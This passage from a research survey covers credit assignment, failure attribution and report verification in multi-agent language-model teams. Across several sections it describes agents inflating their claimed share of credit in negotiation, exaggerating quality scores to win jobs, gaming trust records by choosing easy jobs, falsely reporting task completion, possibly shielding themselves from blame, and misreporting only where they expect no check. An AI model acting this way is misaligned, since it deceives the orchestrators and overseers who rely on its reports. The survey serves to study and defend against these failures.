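| MATH500 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| AMC23 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 82.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
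| Gaokao2023 | 46.2 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| MinervaMath | 16.2 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| AIME25 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

No method was consistently best. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the smaller model's gain of 1.4 points is seven problems. AMC23 has only 40, so SEPO's drop from 42.5% to 35.0% is three problems. Each number comes from a single training run, and another run could easily reverse such small differences.

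CCPO looked somewhat better with a different training algorithm, beating the shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models. But its results on the other tests were mixed, and one team's score on AMC23 fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. CCPO also used extra computation for the Solver's separate attempts.

There may not have been much credit to divide, since MATH500 scores dropped by only 1.4 to 4.6 points when Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three trained teams.

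The study doesn't show that self-reports are enough to assign credit, because SEPO always combined them with a partner's ratings and an outside check of the answer. Li and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with the leave-one-out credits that CCPO had measured, which would have tested directly how accurately the agents rated their own contributions.

### Negotiating over shares

Agents can also bargain over credit. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for doing this when each agent pursues its own reward. In its simplest example, one agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever, which lets the other leave a room and earn 10. The first agent has no reason to pull the lever unless the second offers something in return. The two can earn 9 points together and nothing alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5, and the agent that leaves should give its partner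 5.5.

Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, then asks them for payment if it would help or offers them payment if it would harm. After the task, it calculates the team's total reward and its own contribution, proposes a division, and argues with the others until they agree.

Despite the name, the formula that Hua and colleagues give for this last calculation produces the agent's leave-one-out credit, not a Shapley value. It averages over all possible teams but uses that same credit for each one.

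In a game where four heroes fight a monster, the negotiated shares differed from the researchers' reference shares by an average of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.4 points for a version without the calculation after the task. But the reference shares all lay between 22% and 30%, so giving every hero 25% would have produced an average difference of only 2.0 points.

A harder test used ChatDev, a simulated software company. Hua and colleagues calculated a reference range for each role from its output of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a simple body-mass calculator, the results were:

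| Role | Output | Reference range | Share received |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Programmer | 45 lines of code, 3 fixes | 30.9–47.1% | 25% |
| Chief technology officer | 2 decisions | 5.0–11.7% | 25% |
| Chief product officer | 1 decision, 4 documents | 5.4–14.4% | 20% |
| Chief executive | 3 decisions | 7.5–17.5% | 15% |
| Code reviewer | 7 lines of code, 3 fixes | 11.1–17.9% | 12% |
| Counselor | 3 documents | 2.1–6.4% | 3% |

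The technology officer got as much credit as the programmer, which had written most of the code. The reference range reflects only how much each role produced, so it doesn't measure contribution either.

The agents' arguments in a second project, a painting program, show how they can reach such a division. The programmer asked for up to 40% and argued, "Without me, no app exists." The product officer asked for 25%, the chief executive for 20% and the technology officer for 15%. Those four demands add up to 100%, leaving nothing for the reviewer or the counselor. The six eventually settled on 35% for the programmer, 25% for the reviewer, 20% for the product officer, 10% for the technology officer, and 5% each for the chief executive and the counselor.

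These demands show a weakness of negotiation. The final shares add up to 100% even if every agent began with an inflated claim, so the total no longer reveals the inflation, and the most persuasive agent may still end up with too large a share. The demands don't show that agents inflate their shares when nobody asks them to bargain, because the procedure is for self-interested agents.

### Letting one model divide the reward

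A model that did none of the work has no contribution of its own to overstate. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-MCA, a method in which a central language model divides the team's reward into a number for each agent, and training uses these numbers to improve the agents. Nagpal and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods on simulated tasks such as collecting food and moving goods in a warehouse. The agents were small neural networks choosing simple actions, so the central model did not have to judge persuasive written reports.

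Later methods change what the central model produces. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit methods, describes QLLM, in which the model writes a short program to calculate each agent's credit. Developers can read the program, and it applies the same rule to every run. In *LangMARL* (2026), the model reads the whole run and writes an explanation of each agent's contribution, which then guides changes to that agent's instructions.

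*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) asks a model only for rankings and uses them to train a reward function for each agent. The paper reports that the method still works when some rankings are wrong, so a smaller model can do the ranking. Lepper and colleagues recommend rankings for people as well. In their riddle task, 70% of members claimed more credit than the raters gave them, but only 36% ranked themselves too high.

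A neutral judge can still use the wrong standard. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, described pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. Each contestant's force was

force = strength × effort

where effort is the fraction of their strength that they used. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini read 55 such cases and rated each contestant's credit or blame from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the ratings with those that people had given in an earlier study.

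A contestant with a strength of 10 who uses 30% of it exerts a force of 3, as does a contestant with a strength of 5 who uses 60%. The models gave two such contestants about equal credit, whereas people gave more to the weaker one, who had tried harder. If the pair failed, people put more blame on the stronger one, who had made less effort. Overall, force was the best single explanation of the models' ratings. People's judgments of responsibility depended on effort and on whether more or less effort would have changed the outcome.

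The models' credit ratings still correlated with people's at 0.79 to 0.90. Their blame ratings correlated much less, from −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.46 for GPT-4. A model's agreement with people about successes is therefore a poor reason to trust its judgment of failures.

Ignoring effort may be sensible for software agents, since an orchestrator needs results. Ignoring what would have happened without a contestant's help is a bigger problem. Suppose lifting a box takes a force of 5, and one contestant exerts 6 while the other exerts 3. A judge that assigns credit by force gives the second contestant a third of it, although the first would have lifted the box alone. Such a judge might also reward a sub-agent for a long list of findings that another agent had already reported. All three models are old, and newer ones may judge differently. They were also judging other people's work, so the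 study provides no evidence about self-ratings.

### Training the orchestrator alone

Moonshot's training method for Kimi K2.5 at first avoids dividing credit among sub-agents. K2.5 could run up to 100 of them, and Zhang calls it the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. In the first stage, training changes only the orchestrator and leaves the sub-agents as they are. The reward has the form

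reward = result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

where λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero as training goes on. The two extra terms encourage the orchestrator to delegate and to hand out subtasks that sub-agents can finish. By the end, only the result of the whole job counts. While the second term is active, it would reward false claims of completion if it relied on the sub-agents' own statements.

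Moonshot also measures how long the work takes, in "critical steps". When sub-agents run at the same time, only the slowest one's steps count. If three of them take 10, 20 and 40 steps, the group adds 40 steps, not 70. The orchestrator can lower this number by dividing the work more evenly, but starting extra agents doesn't lower it unless they shorten the longest part.

With the sub-agents fixed, nobody has to decide which of them deserves the reward. A misleading report can still spoil the result, and the orchestrator may learn to split the task differently or rely less on such reports, but the sub-agent that wrote it doesn't change. Zhang describes a later stage that trains the orchestrator and the sub-agents together, so credit must again be divided among them. Moonshot has not published all the details. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also trains both roles together, in teams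 of research agents, and adjusts each sub-agent's training signal according to how much its report contributed to the team's work.

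## Finding the agent responsible for a failure

When a team of agents gets something wrong, a developer needs to know which agent to fix. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step where a correction would have made the failed run succeed. It concerns one mistake in one run, whereas Shapley values measure how much an agent's presence is worth on average over many runs.

Language models are still not good at identifying which agent caused a failure. On the best-known benchmark, recent methods identify the right agent in about half of the runs, and finding the exact step at fault is harder. Polling the agents that did the work gives better answers than using one outside model, as long as the agents vote before seeing each other's answers.

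### The first, last and decisive errors

Suppose a user asks how much the payments service refunded in March. The right answer is $48,000, and three agents work on it:

| Step | Agent | Action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Finder | Opens the February records by mistake |
| 2 | Finder | Notices, and passes on the March records |
| 3 | Analyst | Adds up the refunds, but includes $4,000 of refunds that never went through |
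| 4 | Writer | Sees that the total doesn't match the ledger, ignores this, and reports $52,000 |

The first error, in step 1, did no harm. The last is the Writer's. Following up the mismatch would have saved the answer, but so would a correct sum in step 3. The usual definition picks the earliest step that would have been enough:

decisive step = min { *t* : the run failed, but succeeds if step *t* alone is corrected }

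The Analyst therefore made the decisive error. Choosing the earliest step is only a convention, and a developer might reasonably work on the Writer instead, since a Writer that acted on mismatches would also catch other agents' mistakes.

The definition fails when either of two errors alone would make the result wrong. If the Finder had passed on the February records, the Analyst had still counted the failed refunds, and there had been no ledger to compare with, correcting only one agent would have left the total wrong. No step would then be decisive, even though both agents had made serious mistakes.

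### Reading the log or rerunning the job

Most later work builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. People read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, and language models were then tested against these labels. A model either processed the whole log at once or went through it step by step, checking after each step whether the decisive error had happened yet. Processing the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the step. The main reported accuracies were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

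The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, and both methods have to guess this because their models only read the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading can't separate a step that caused the failure from one that merely came before it. For example, the Finder's slip in step 1 looks bad in the log but didn't change the outcome.

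Researchers can test a guess about which step caused a failure by restoring the team to the moment before that step, changing the step, and letting the team carry on. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent take the step again, instead of writing a correction, and measures how much the outcomes shift. It uses Shapley values where several steps interact. Its validation so far has used artificial examples with known causes.

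FAMAS, another method from 2025, repeats the job many times and uses an idea from software debugging. Tang, Mei and colleagues describe it as assigning "suspicion scores". In this kind of analysis, an action scores high if it appears often in failed runs and rarely in successful ones. The analysis doesn't require a theory of what the agent should have done, but the repeated runs are expensive, and an action can accompany failure without causing it.

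*AgenTracer* (2025) reruns jobs only to produce training data. It finds decisive steps by replaying failed runs with changes, and it also plants errors at known steps. A small model trained on these examples diagnoses new failures by reading the log. On Who&When, this model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing agent teams, including MetaGPT, by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is probably the better evidence that its diagnoses are useful.

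### Making the agents the auditors

The agents that did the work already know their roles and what they saw. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested whether they could also find the fault:

1. A model lists everything that could have gone wrong, including agents, software, equipment and people.
2. Each agent gets its usual role and the parts of the log it took part in. It reviews its own conduct and that of the others, cites evidence, and names suspects or says that it saw nothing wrong.
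3. Each agent reads a summary of all the reviews and can question any other agent.
4. Each agent votes in private, marking every item on the list with a 1 (at fault) or a 0.
5. A program adds up the votes.

The score of component *j* is Σ *wᵢvᵢⱼ*, where *vᵢⱼ* is agent *i*'s vote on it and *wᵢ* is the weight of that agent's ballot:

*wᵢ* = 0.25 + ½ (1 − *dᵢ*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of components and *dᵢ* is the number of places where the ballot differs from one that accuses only agent *i* itself. With 15 components, a confession counts for 0.75 and an accusation against one other agent for 0.68. Equal weights would have produced the same verdict every time.

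Besides Who&When, the researchers used two systems in which they had planted faults. RehabTeam has three agents that plan robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy. TradingAgents has 12 that make investment decisions, and in one scenario its news analyst invents a corporate scandal. The outside judge was the same model in a single call, with the full log. These are the percentages of correct verdicts, with votes taken at different points in the procedure:

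| System and model | Outside judge | Vote straight from the log | Vote after own review | Vote after reading all reviews | Vote after questioning |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 32 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
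| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
| TradingAgents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

The first version of the paper presented peer interrogation as central to the method. The revised version tested each phase separately and found that interrogation used the most resources and contributed the least. Agents that reviewed their own part of the job and then voted, without consulting anyone, beat the outside judge in all nine rows of results. The full procedure beat the judge in eight and was never significantly better than the shorter one.

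TradingAgents shows why discussion can make a committee's verdict worse. One of its data feeds contained financial results from the future, which was odd but harmless. Most agents mentioned this in their reviews, but when voting alone, they still named the component whose fault they thought most serious, which was usually the culprit. After reading that the others suspected the analyst that used the feed, an agent often kept its own suspect and added that analyst. The innocent analyst then had at least as many votes as the culprit. With the two larger models, the committee switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in about half of all cases.

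The committee's advantage over the outside judge is less impressive than it looks. The program that added up the agents' votes was given the number of faulty components, but the judge was not. The committee could therefore get a perfect score even if every agent named too many components, while the judge was marked wrong for naming one extra. The judge was also weak. DeepSeek's 31% on Who&When is about what random guessing would give, since most cases had three agents. Because the committee had several votes and the judge had only one, a panel of outside judges might close some of the gap.

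Even the shorter procedure used about 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the judge on the two systems with planted faults. With questioning, the ratio rose to as much as 111.

### Whether agents shield themselves

With this method, a faulty agent might vote for another agent instead of itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues do not report how often faulty agents did this.

In one TradingAgents scenario, a researcher agent was supposed to make the best case for an investment but undermined it. The committees, voting independently, identified the agent in only six of 51 runs. They probably missed it because the fault was hard to see, not to protect themselves, since the outside judge had no stake in the result and identified the agent in only two of 51.

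The agents also had little reason to lie. Their instructions told them that acknowledging their own mistakes might be necessary, the ballots were private, and nothing happened to an agent that confessed. Okada and colleagues' agents, which together accepted nearly all the blame for failures, had nothing to gain by shifting it either. Incentives strongly affected reporting in *DECEPEVAL*, so agents that lose future jobs when they are blamed could behave quite differently.

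There is better evidence that models overlook their own errors without any motive. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that placed an identically worded wrong claim either in a model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from a user, a tool or its memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from somewhere else. The claims came from mathematics and logic problems, not from disputes over blame. Still, an agent with this tendency would tend to find other agents' mistakes and miss its own, which would look just like self-protection.

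Outside judges have their own biases. RehabTeam's diagnosing doctor acts first, so its errors affect everything after it. In 180 trials where the doctor was at fault, alone or with others, the judge gave a fully correct verdict three times. It typically blamed a later component or reported no fault. Agents that voted after their own review got 89 right.

### High scores without real checking

Planted errors give a benchmark reliable labels because the researcher knows where each error is. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects a failure. This method has produced 12,326 failed runs. But planted errors can leave traces unrelated to the mistake.

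*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such traces in the text-game part of that benchmark. The injected step was the last one with any recorded reasoning in 310 of 311 runs, so a rule that always picked that step was right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no training on the benchmark, scored 56% to 59%.

Models trained on these labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in task-related reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points, while the two untrained models they tested this way lost at most nine. A developer who chose a judge by the original scores would have picked one that had mainly learned to detect where the reasoning stopped.

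The mix of failures can also determine which method looks best. On AFTraj, a benchmark that combines planted and natural errors, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier applied to one turn at a time each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found more of the planted errors (65.7% vs. 48.1%) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% vs. 54.5%). The tasks may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work. The natural errors are still the more relevant test for a developer diagnosing real failures.

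Results also depend on the scoring rule. On Aegis, where several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When credit required naming the exact set of faulty agents, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Whether there is one right answer

People who label failures have to judge which mistake mattered. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can often plausibly be held responsible for a failure, so a benchmark with one label per run will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

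Agreement can depend on how fine the question is. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) measured agreement on the cause of a failure, rather than on the agent responsible, using κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. κ was 0.98 on simple factual questions, but only 0.33 for the exact cause on tasks where the label depended on evidence in the log. A language model proposed the second set of labels and one author accepted all 200 proposals, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between independent people.

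The result of rerunning a failed job depends on which model does the rerun, so it doesn't fully settle which agent was responsible. A strong model may recover from a mistake that would make a weak one fail. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) compared the steps where a correction helped most when different models finished the job. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this step was the same for two other models as for the original agent in 86% to 90% of cases, since one correction was usually the best. In WebShop, a simulated online store, there was no obvious best correction. In one comparison, repairs at the steps that were best for another model raised the original agent's reward by 0.10, compared with 0.17 for repairs at the steps that were best for the original agent. A developer should therefore rerun the failure with the model that will do the job.

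The restored starting point may also be slightly wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored snapshots of 24 moments in a test environment where tools failed at random. At a tool failure rate of 20%, the restored runs departed from the original in 20 of 24 cases, although the snapshots were identical. The snapshots had omitted the random number generator's position, and saving it too removed every difference. The restored copies agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The final scores did not change in this test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model.

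Failures with several causes are harder for every method. On RehabTeam, DeepSeek agents that voted after their own review were right in 86% of the runs with one fault and 52% of the runs with two or more. The outside judge was right in 32% and 10%, respectively.

### When the instruction was wrong

The error may also come from outside the agent that appears to have made it. Suppose the orchestrator had told the Analyst to add up "all refund requests". The Analyst would have followed the instruction correctly, and the wrong number would still have first appeared in step 3. The instruction came before that step, and correcting it would have fixed the run, so by the usual definition the orchestrator would be responsible. A judge that starts reading at the sub-agents' work can't reach that verdict. The sub-agent that gave a song's release year when the user had meant a novel was in the same position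 as the Analyst.

Bad instructions seem to be a serious source of failure. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. An agent can also inherit damaged work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 36.5% of the bugs when they had to build on their earlier work, and 58.9% when the researchers reset the program to a correct state before each bug. The researchers attributed 48% of the later failures to inherited problems.

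To catch such cases, the log has to include the user's request, the orchestrator's instructions and the state of the files each agent received. The auditor also has to treat the handoff as a step that can be wrong.

### Training on failed runs

Developers can also use a diagnosis to train the agents, but a simple approach can penalize the wrong ones. One existing method for single models finds the first error in a chain of reasoning and marks everything after it as invalid. In a team, some later messages may be attempts to correct that error. If the Writer had questioned the Analyst's total and the Analyst had insisted on it, this method would penalize the Writer's question along with the Analyst's mistake.

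*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating successes and failures differently. After a success, agents share the credit by Shapley value. After a failure, training locates the first error and teaches the agents to prefer messages that try to correct it over messages that make it worse. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and it would depend on finding the first error reliably. If the diagnosis attributed the Analyst's incorrect sum to the Writer, training would change the wrong agent.

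## Choosing whom to trust and how often to check

An orchestrator has to choose an agent before there is any work to inspect, and afterward it usually lacks the resources to check everything. Agents' own claims of quality are a poor basis for the choice if some agents exaggerate. Records of past work are better, but they are often short or out of date. How often to check depends on how much harm a false report would do and, if agents learn from rewards, on how much they gain by making one.

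### Routing by claimed quality

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated an orchestrator that always gives the job to the agent with the highest quality score. The ten agents had true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02, and the other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, so their claims ranked highest. Prakash ran each selection method on 100 tasks and calculated the quality of each result as the chosen agent's true quality plus a little random noise.

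| How the orchestrator chose | Average quality of results | Jobs that went to an exaggerating agent |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 100% |
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 0% |

Choosing agents by their self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random because the agents that exaggerated were also weak. The orchestrator sends every job to the agent that claims the highest score, so it does worse than random choice whenever that agent's true quality is below the pool's average. If only the best agent had exaggerated, its claims would have done no harm.

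The 0.95 is a best case because the simulation used the agents' true qualities as their attested scores, whereas real measurements contain errors. Prakash also varied the share of exaggerating agents from 10% to 70%, as well as the size of the exaggeration and the size of the pool. Self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. They could still beat random choice when fewer agents exaggerated or the exaggerations were smaller.

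A small test with real models gave a weaker result. Prakash assigned claimed scores of 0.85 to Claude Sonnet, 0.80 to Claude Haiku, and 0.95 to a second Haiku that could answer in only one or two sentences. Sonnet then graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. Routing by claims always picked the restricted Haiku and averaged 8.90, compared with 9.30 for random choice. Attested routing always picked Sonnet, which avoided the damage from the false claim, but its average of 9.30 only matched random choice. Ten tasks is a very small sample, and Sonnet graded some of its own answers. Neither test shows how often real agents exaggerate, because Prakash wrote the claims.

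### Who stands behind a score

Prakash's proposed remedy is to label every quality score with its origin. The labels belong to the LLM Delegate Protocol, a set of rules for passing jobs between agents, and there are four of them:

| Label | Who measured the quality | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Self-claimed | The agent | The agent may exaggerate |
| Runtime-observed | The software that sends the agent its jobs, from recent results | The software needs a way to tell good results from bad |
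| Issuer-attested | A trusted third party, such as an organization's evaluation service | The score is only as good as the issuer |
| Externally benchmarked | An outside service that uses standard tests | The tests may not resemble the job |

Each label applies to one skill, so an agent may have a benchmarked score for coding and only a self-claimed score for creative writing. For the same skill, a benchmarked 0.85 should count for more than a self-claimed 0.95. The scores on an A2A card are self-claimed even if the card is signed.

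Attested scores also go out of date when someone updates the model behind the agent. The protocol therefore requires an attested score to identify its issuer and indicate how recent it is. Prakash leaves open how issuers would sign scores and when scores would expire, so orchestrators don't yet have a working system for this.

Even a recent benchmark score can mislead. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that a score can be accurate about one run but misleading about the agent, for example when the agent fails because of a fault in the test's packaging. It proposes checking whether each recorded score is reproducible, earned, honest, and supported by the benchmark's own grading rules.

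### Track records

An orchestrator that uses the same agents repeatedly can keep its own scores, but the usual problem is a lack of data. An agent that succeeds in nine of its first ten jobs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98% (a 95% confidence interval). To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of an agent's reports are false, the orchestrator would need to check 59 reports and find none false, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

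Splitting the record by skill makes each part shorter still. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied this problem with results from 14 agents on AppWorld, the benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments, and a third was best for music. To estimate skill from few jobs, they borrow evidence from related skills. With one related skill, the formula is

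trust = (*n*₁*s*₁ + β*n*₂*s*₂) / (*n*₁ + β*n*₂)

where *n*₁ is the number of jobs that the agent has done with the required skill and *s*₁ is its average score on them. *n*₂ and *s*₂ are the same for the related skill, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the related jobs count.

Suppose Ash has done two security reviews with an average score of 0.5 and 20 ordinary code reviews with an average of 0.9. With β = 0, the orchestrator ignores the code reviews and gives Ash a trust score of 0.5. With β = 1, it treats all 22 jobs alike and the score is 0.86. With β = 0.1, the score is 0.7.

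Xia and Wang found that this helps only when agents differ a lot, there are few jobs per skill, and performance on one skill predicts performance on another. Otherwise, the agent with the best overall record is hard to beat. The AppWorld agents met these conditions, but the gain was small.

Borrowing evidence also lets an agent earn trust in a hard skill by succeeding at an easy one. If the agent has never used the hard skill, *n*₁ is zero and the formula reduces to *s*₂, whatever the value of β, so one perfect result on the easy skill gives the agent a perfect score on the hard one. In one test of this attack, the average shortfall from the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attestation doesn't help, because the easy result can be genuine. The orchestrator can refuse to borrow evidence for agents with no jobs in the required skill, which limits the attack but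 doesn't stop an agent that does a few such jobs first.

An agent can also improve its record by choosing easier jobs, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Say one agent succeeds at 95% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, and accepts only easy ones. Another succeeds at 98% and 70%, and takes equal numbers of both. Their overall success rates are 95% and 84%, so the weaker agent looks better. Clients can also distort records by falsely reporting that a competitor's agent failed.

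Old results become less informative when a developer changes an agent's model, instructions or tools. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, let them fade. For a single type of task, their rule comes down to

new record = γ × old record + η × result

where the result is 1 if the agent was right and −1 if it was wrong, η sets the weight of a new result, and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a result keeps about 35% of its weight after ten more jobs, and the whole record holds about as much information as 19 equally weighted jobs. A lower γ would respond to an update sooner but make the record noisier.

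The full method also uses results from similar tasks, so an orchestrator has some evidence to use when a new type of task comes up. In a test where the reliable agent changed, the method raised a small central model's accuracy from 46% to 71%. Accuracy improved as more results became available, but someone outside the team has to supply the result after each job. A record built from sub-agents' own completion reports would contain only their claims about their own work.

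Language models seem able to use such a history once they have it. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models used past interactions to pick the most reliable of four agents more than 90% of the time on a broad set of exam-style questions. On a harder set, recent large models still did so more than 85% of the time, while two small ones managed 40% to 52.5%. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Getting trustworthy results into the history is probably harder than using it.

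A record of successes also doesn't measure how much an agent contributed. An orchestrator could record contributions instead, but calculating exact Shapley values for one round can cost thousands of dollars. And no record guarantees that an agent has finished a particular job. Ash had an excellent record when it stopped after 60 files.

### Chains of delegation

The choice becomes harder when the chosen agent hires others. Suppose agent A delegates a job to B, and B delegates part of it to C, which A has never dealt with. A may not even know that C exists, because B may want to keep its supplier secret. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent verify the next one down and vouch for it:

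1. C returns its work to B.
2. B checks the work and signs a statement about it, for example that the subtask is complete, with a quality score of 0.87, and used five GPU-hours.
3. B combines C's work with its own and sends A the result, along with every signed statement from further down the chain.
4. A checks B's own work, and checks from the signed statements that B verified C's work properly.

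Responsibility follows the same path, so if C's mistake costs A money, A makes its claim against B, and B makes its own against C. In a long chain, a user can't reasonably inspect every agent, so the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the user for new authority.

The scheme depends on B being a competent and honest checker. A signature proves that B made the statement, but B may have signed without opening C's work. A could then receive a false report with a complete set of valid signatures. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's checking process, but the certifier must then be competent and honest too. Their framework is a design that they have not tested in experiments.

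False reports add up across a team, as unfinished shares of a job do. If 5% of reports are false and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 reports are all true is only 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a false-report rate of about 0.5%. Catching and correcting 80% of false reports would cut the rate from 5% to 1% and raise the chance that all 20 are true to 82%.

This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but if all 20 agents run on the same model, they may fail on the same kind of file. In the extreme case, the reports are either all true or all false. The chance that all are true is then 95%, but comparing the reports with one another would never reveal an error.

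### When a check pays for itself

Whether to check a report depends on these quantities:

- *r*, the share of reports that are false
- *L*, the loss from accepting a false report
- *d*, the share of false reports that the check catches
- *c*, the cost of the check
- *a*, the share of true reports that the check wrongly rejects
- *W*, the cost of each wrong rejection, such as repeating good work

Without a check, the average loss per report is *rL*. With one, it is *c* + *r*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *r*)*aW*, which is the cost of checking, plus the losses it misses, plus the cost of false alarms. The check therefore pays if

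*rdL* > *c* + (1 − *r*)*aW*

Suppose 5% of reports are false and each false report that gets accepted costs $200. A check costs $1 per report, catches 90% of false reports, and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, with each wrong rejection costing $10. On average, the check saves $9 per report and costs $1.19, including 19 cents for wrong rejections. If accepting a false report cost only $2, the check would save just 9 cents per report. That is less than the 19 cents lost to wrong rejections, so the check would lose money even if it were free to run.

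The completion gate for file copies added at most 17% to model costs, and more than a third of the agents' trials had ended in a false report of success. The gate would therefore probably be worth its cost even if each false report caused a loss of about half the cost of the job.

Both sides of the inequality grow in proportion to the number of reports checked. So if checking doesn't change the agents' behavior, the orchestrator should check either every report of a given kind or none. For example, it might check every finding of "no problems" in a payments service and no summaries of meeting notes. It should still check a small random sample of the reports it would otherwise skip, because without one it can't estimate *r*.

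Limited capacity can rule out checking every report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of catching a persistent fault over *k* rounds of inspection as

1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)ᵏ

where the inspector examines *m* of *n* items each round. An orchestrator that checks eight of 20 reports, with a method that catches 80% of false ones, has a 32% chance of catching any particular false report. If the same agent makes the same false report in three rounds, the chance rises to 68.6%. Many harmful reports happen only once, so the 32% is often the relevant figure.

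### When agents respond to checks

Checks can also discourage false reports. Let *g* be what an agent gains, compared with reporting honestly, from a false report that nobody detects. Let *F* be what it loses, again compared with reporting honestly, if someone does detect it. If the chance of detection is *p*, a false report brings an average gain of

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*

This is negative when

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *F*)

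If the loss is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough.

The result comes from the theory of inspection games, which researchers developed partly for arms control. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the threshold for a state that might violate a treaty and for a passenger who might not buy a ticket. With a fare of $3 and a fine of $60, a fare dodger gains $3 if not checked and loses $57 if checked, so inspectors need to check 5% of passengers.

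In theory, the fines should then just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in Munich they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them. Similarly, an agent that can tell which of its reports will be checked could misreport only in the others.

Since *p* is the chance of detection, an imperfect check has to happen more often. If it catches a share *d* of false reports, the orchestrator must check more than *g* / [*d*(*g* + *F*)] of them. If *d* is below *g* / (*g* + *F*), even checking every report is not enough. False alarms raise the required rate further, because they make honest reporting less rewarding. If a false alarm brings the same loss *F*, the rate becomes

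*g* / [*d*(*g* + *F*) − *aF*]

With *g* = 1, *F* = 4, *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.05, the orchestrator has to check about 23% of reports instead of 20%.

Economists call a related problem "costly state verification". In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), one party knows its own income and the other has to pay to verify it. A simple contract calls for an audit whenever the reported income is low. Townsend showed that randomly auditing only some of those reports can be better for both sides, because the threat of an audit still keeps reports honest and there are fewer audits to pay for.

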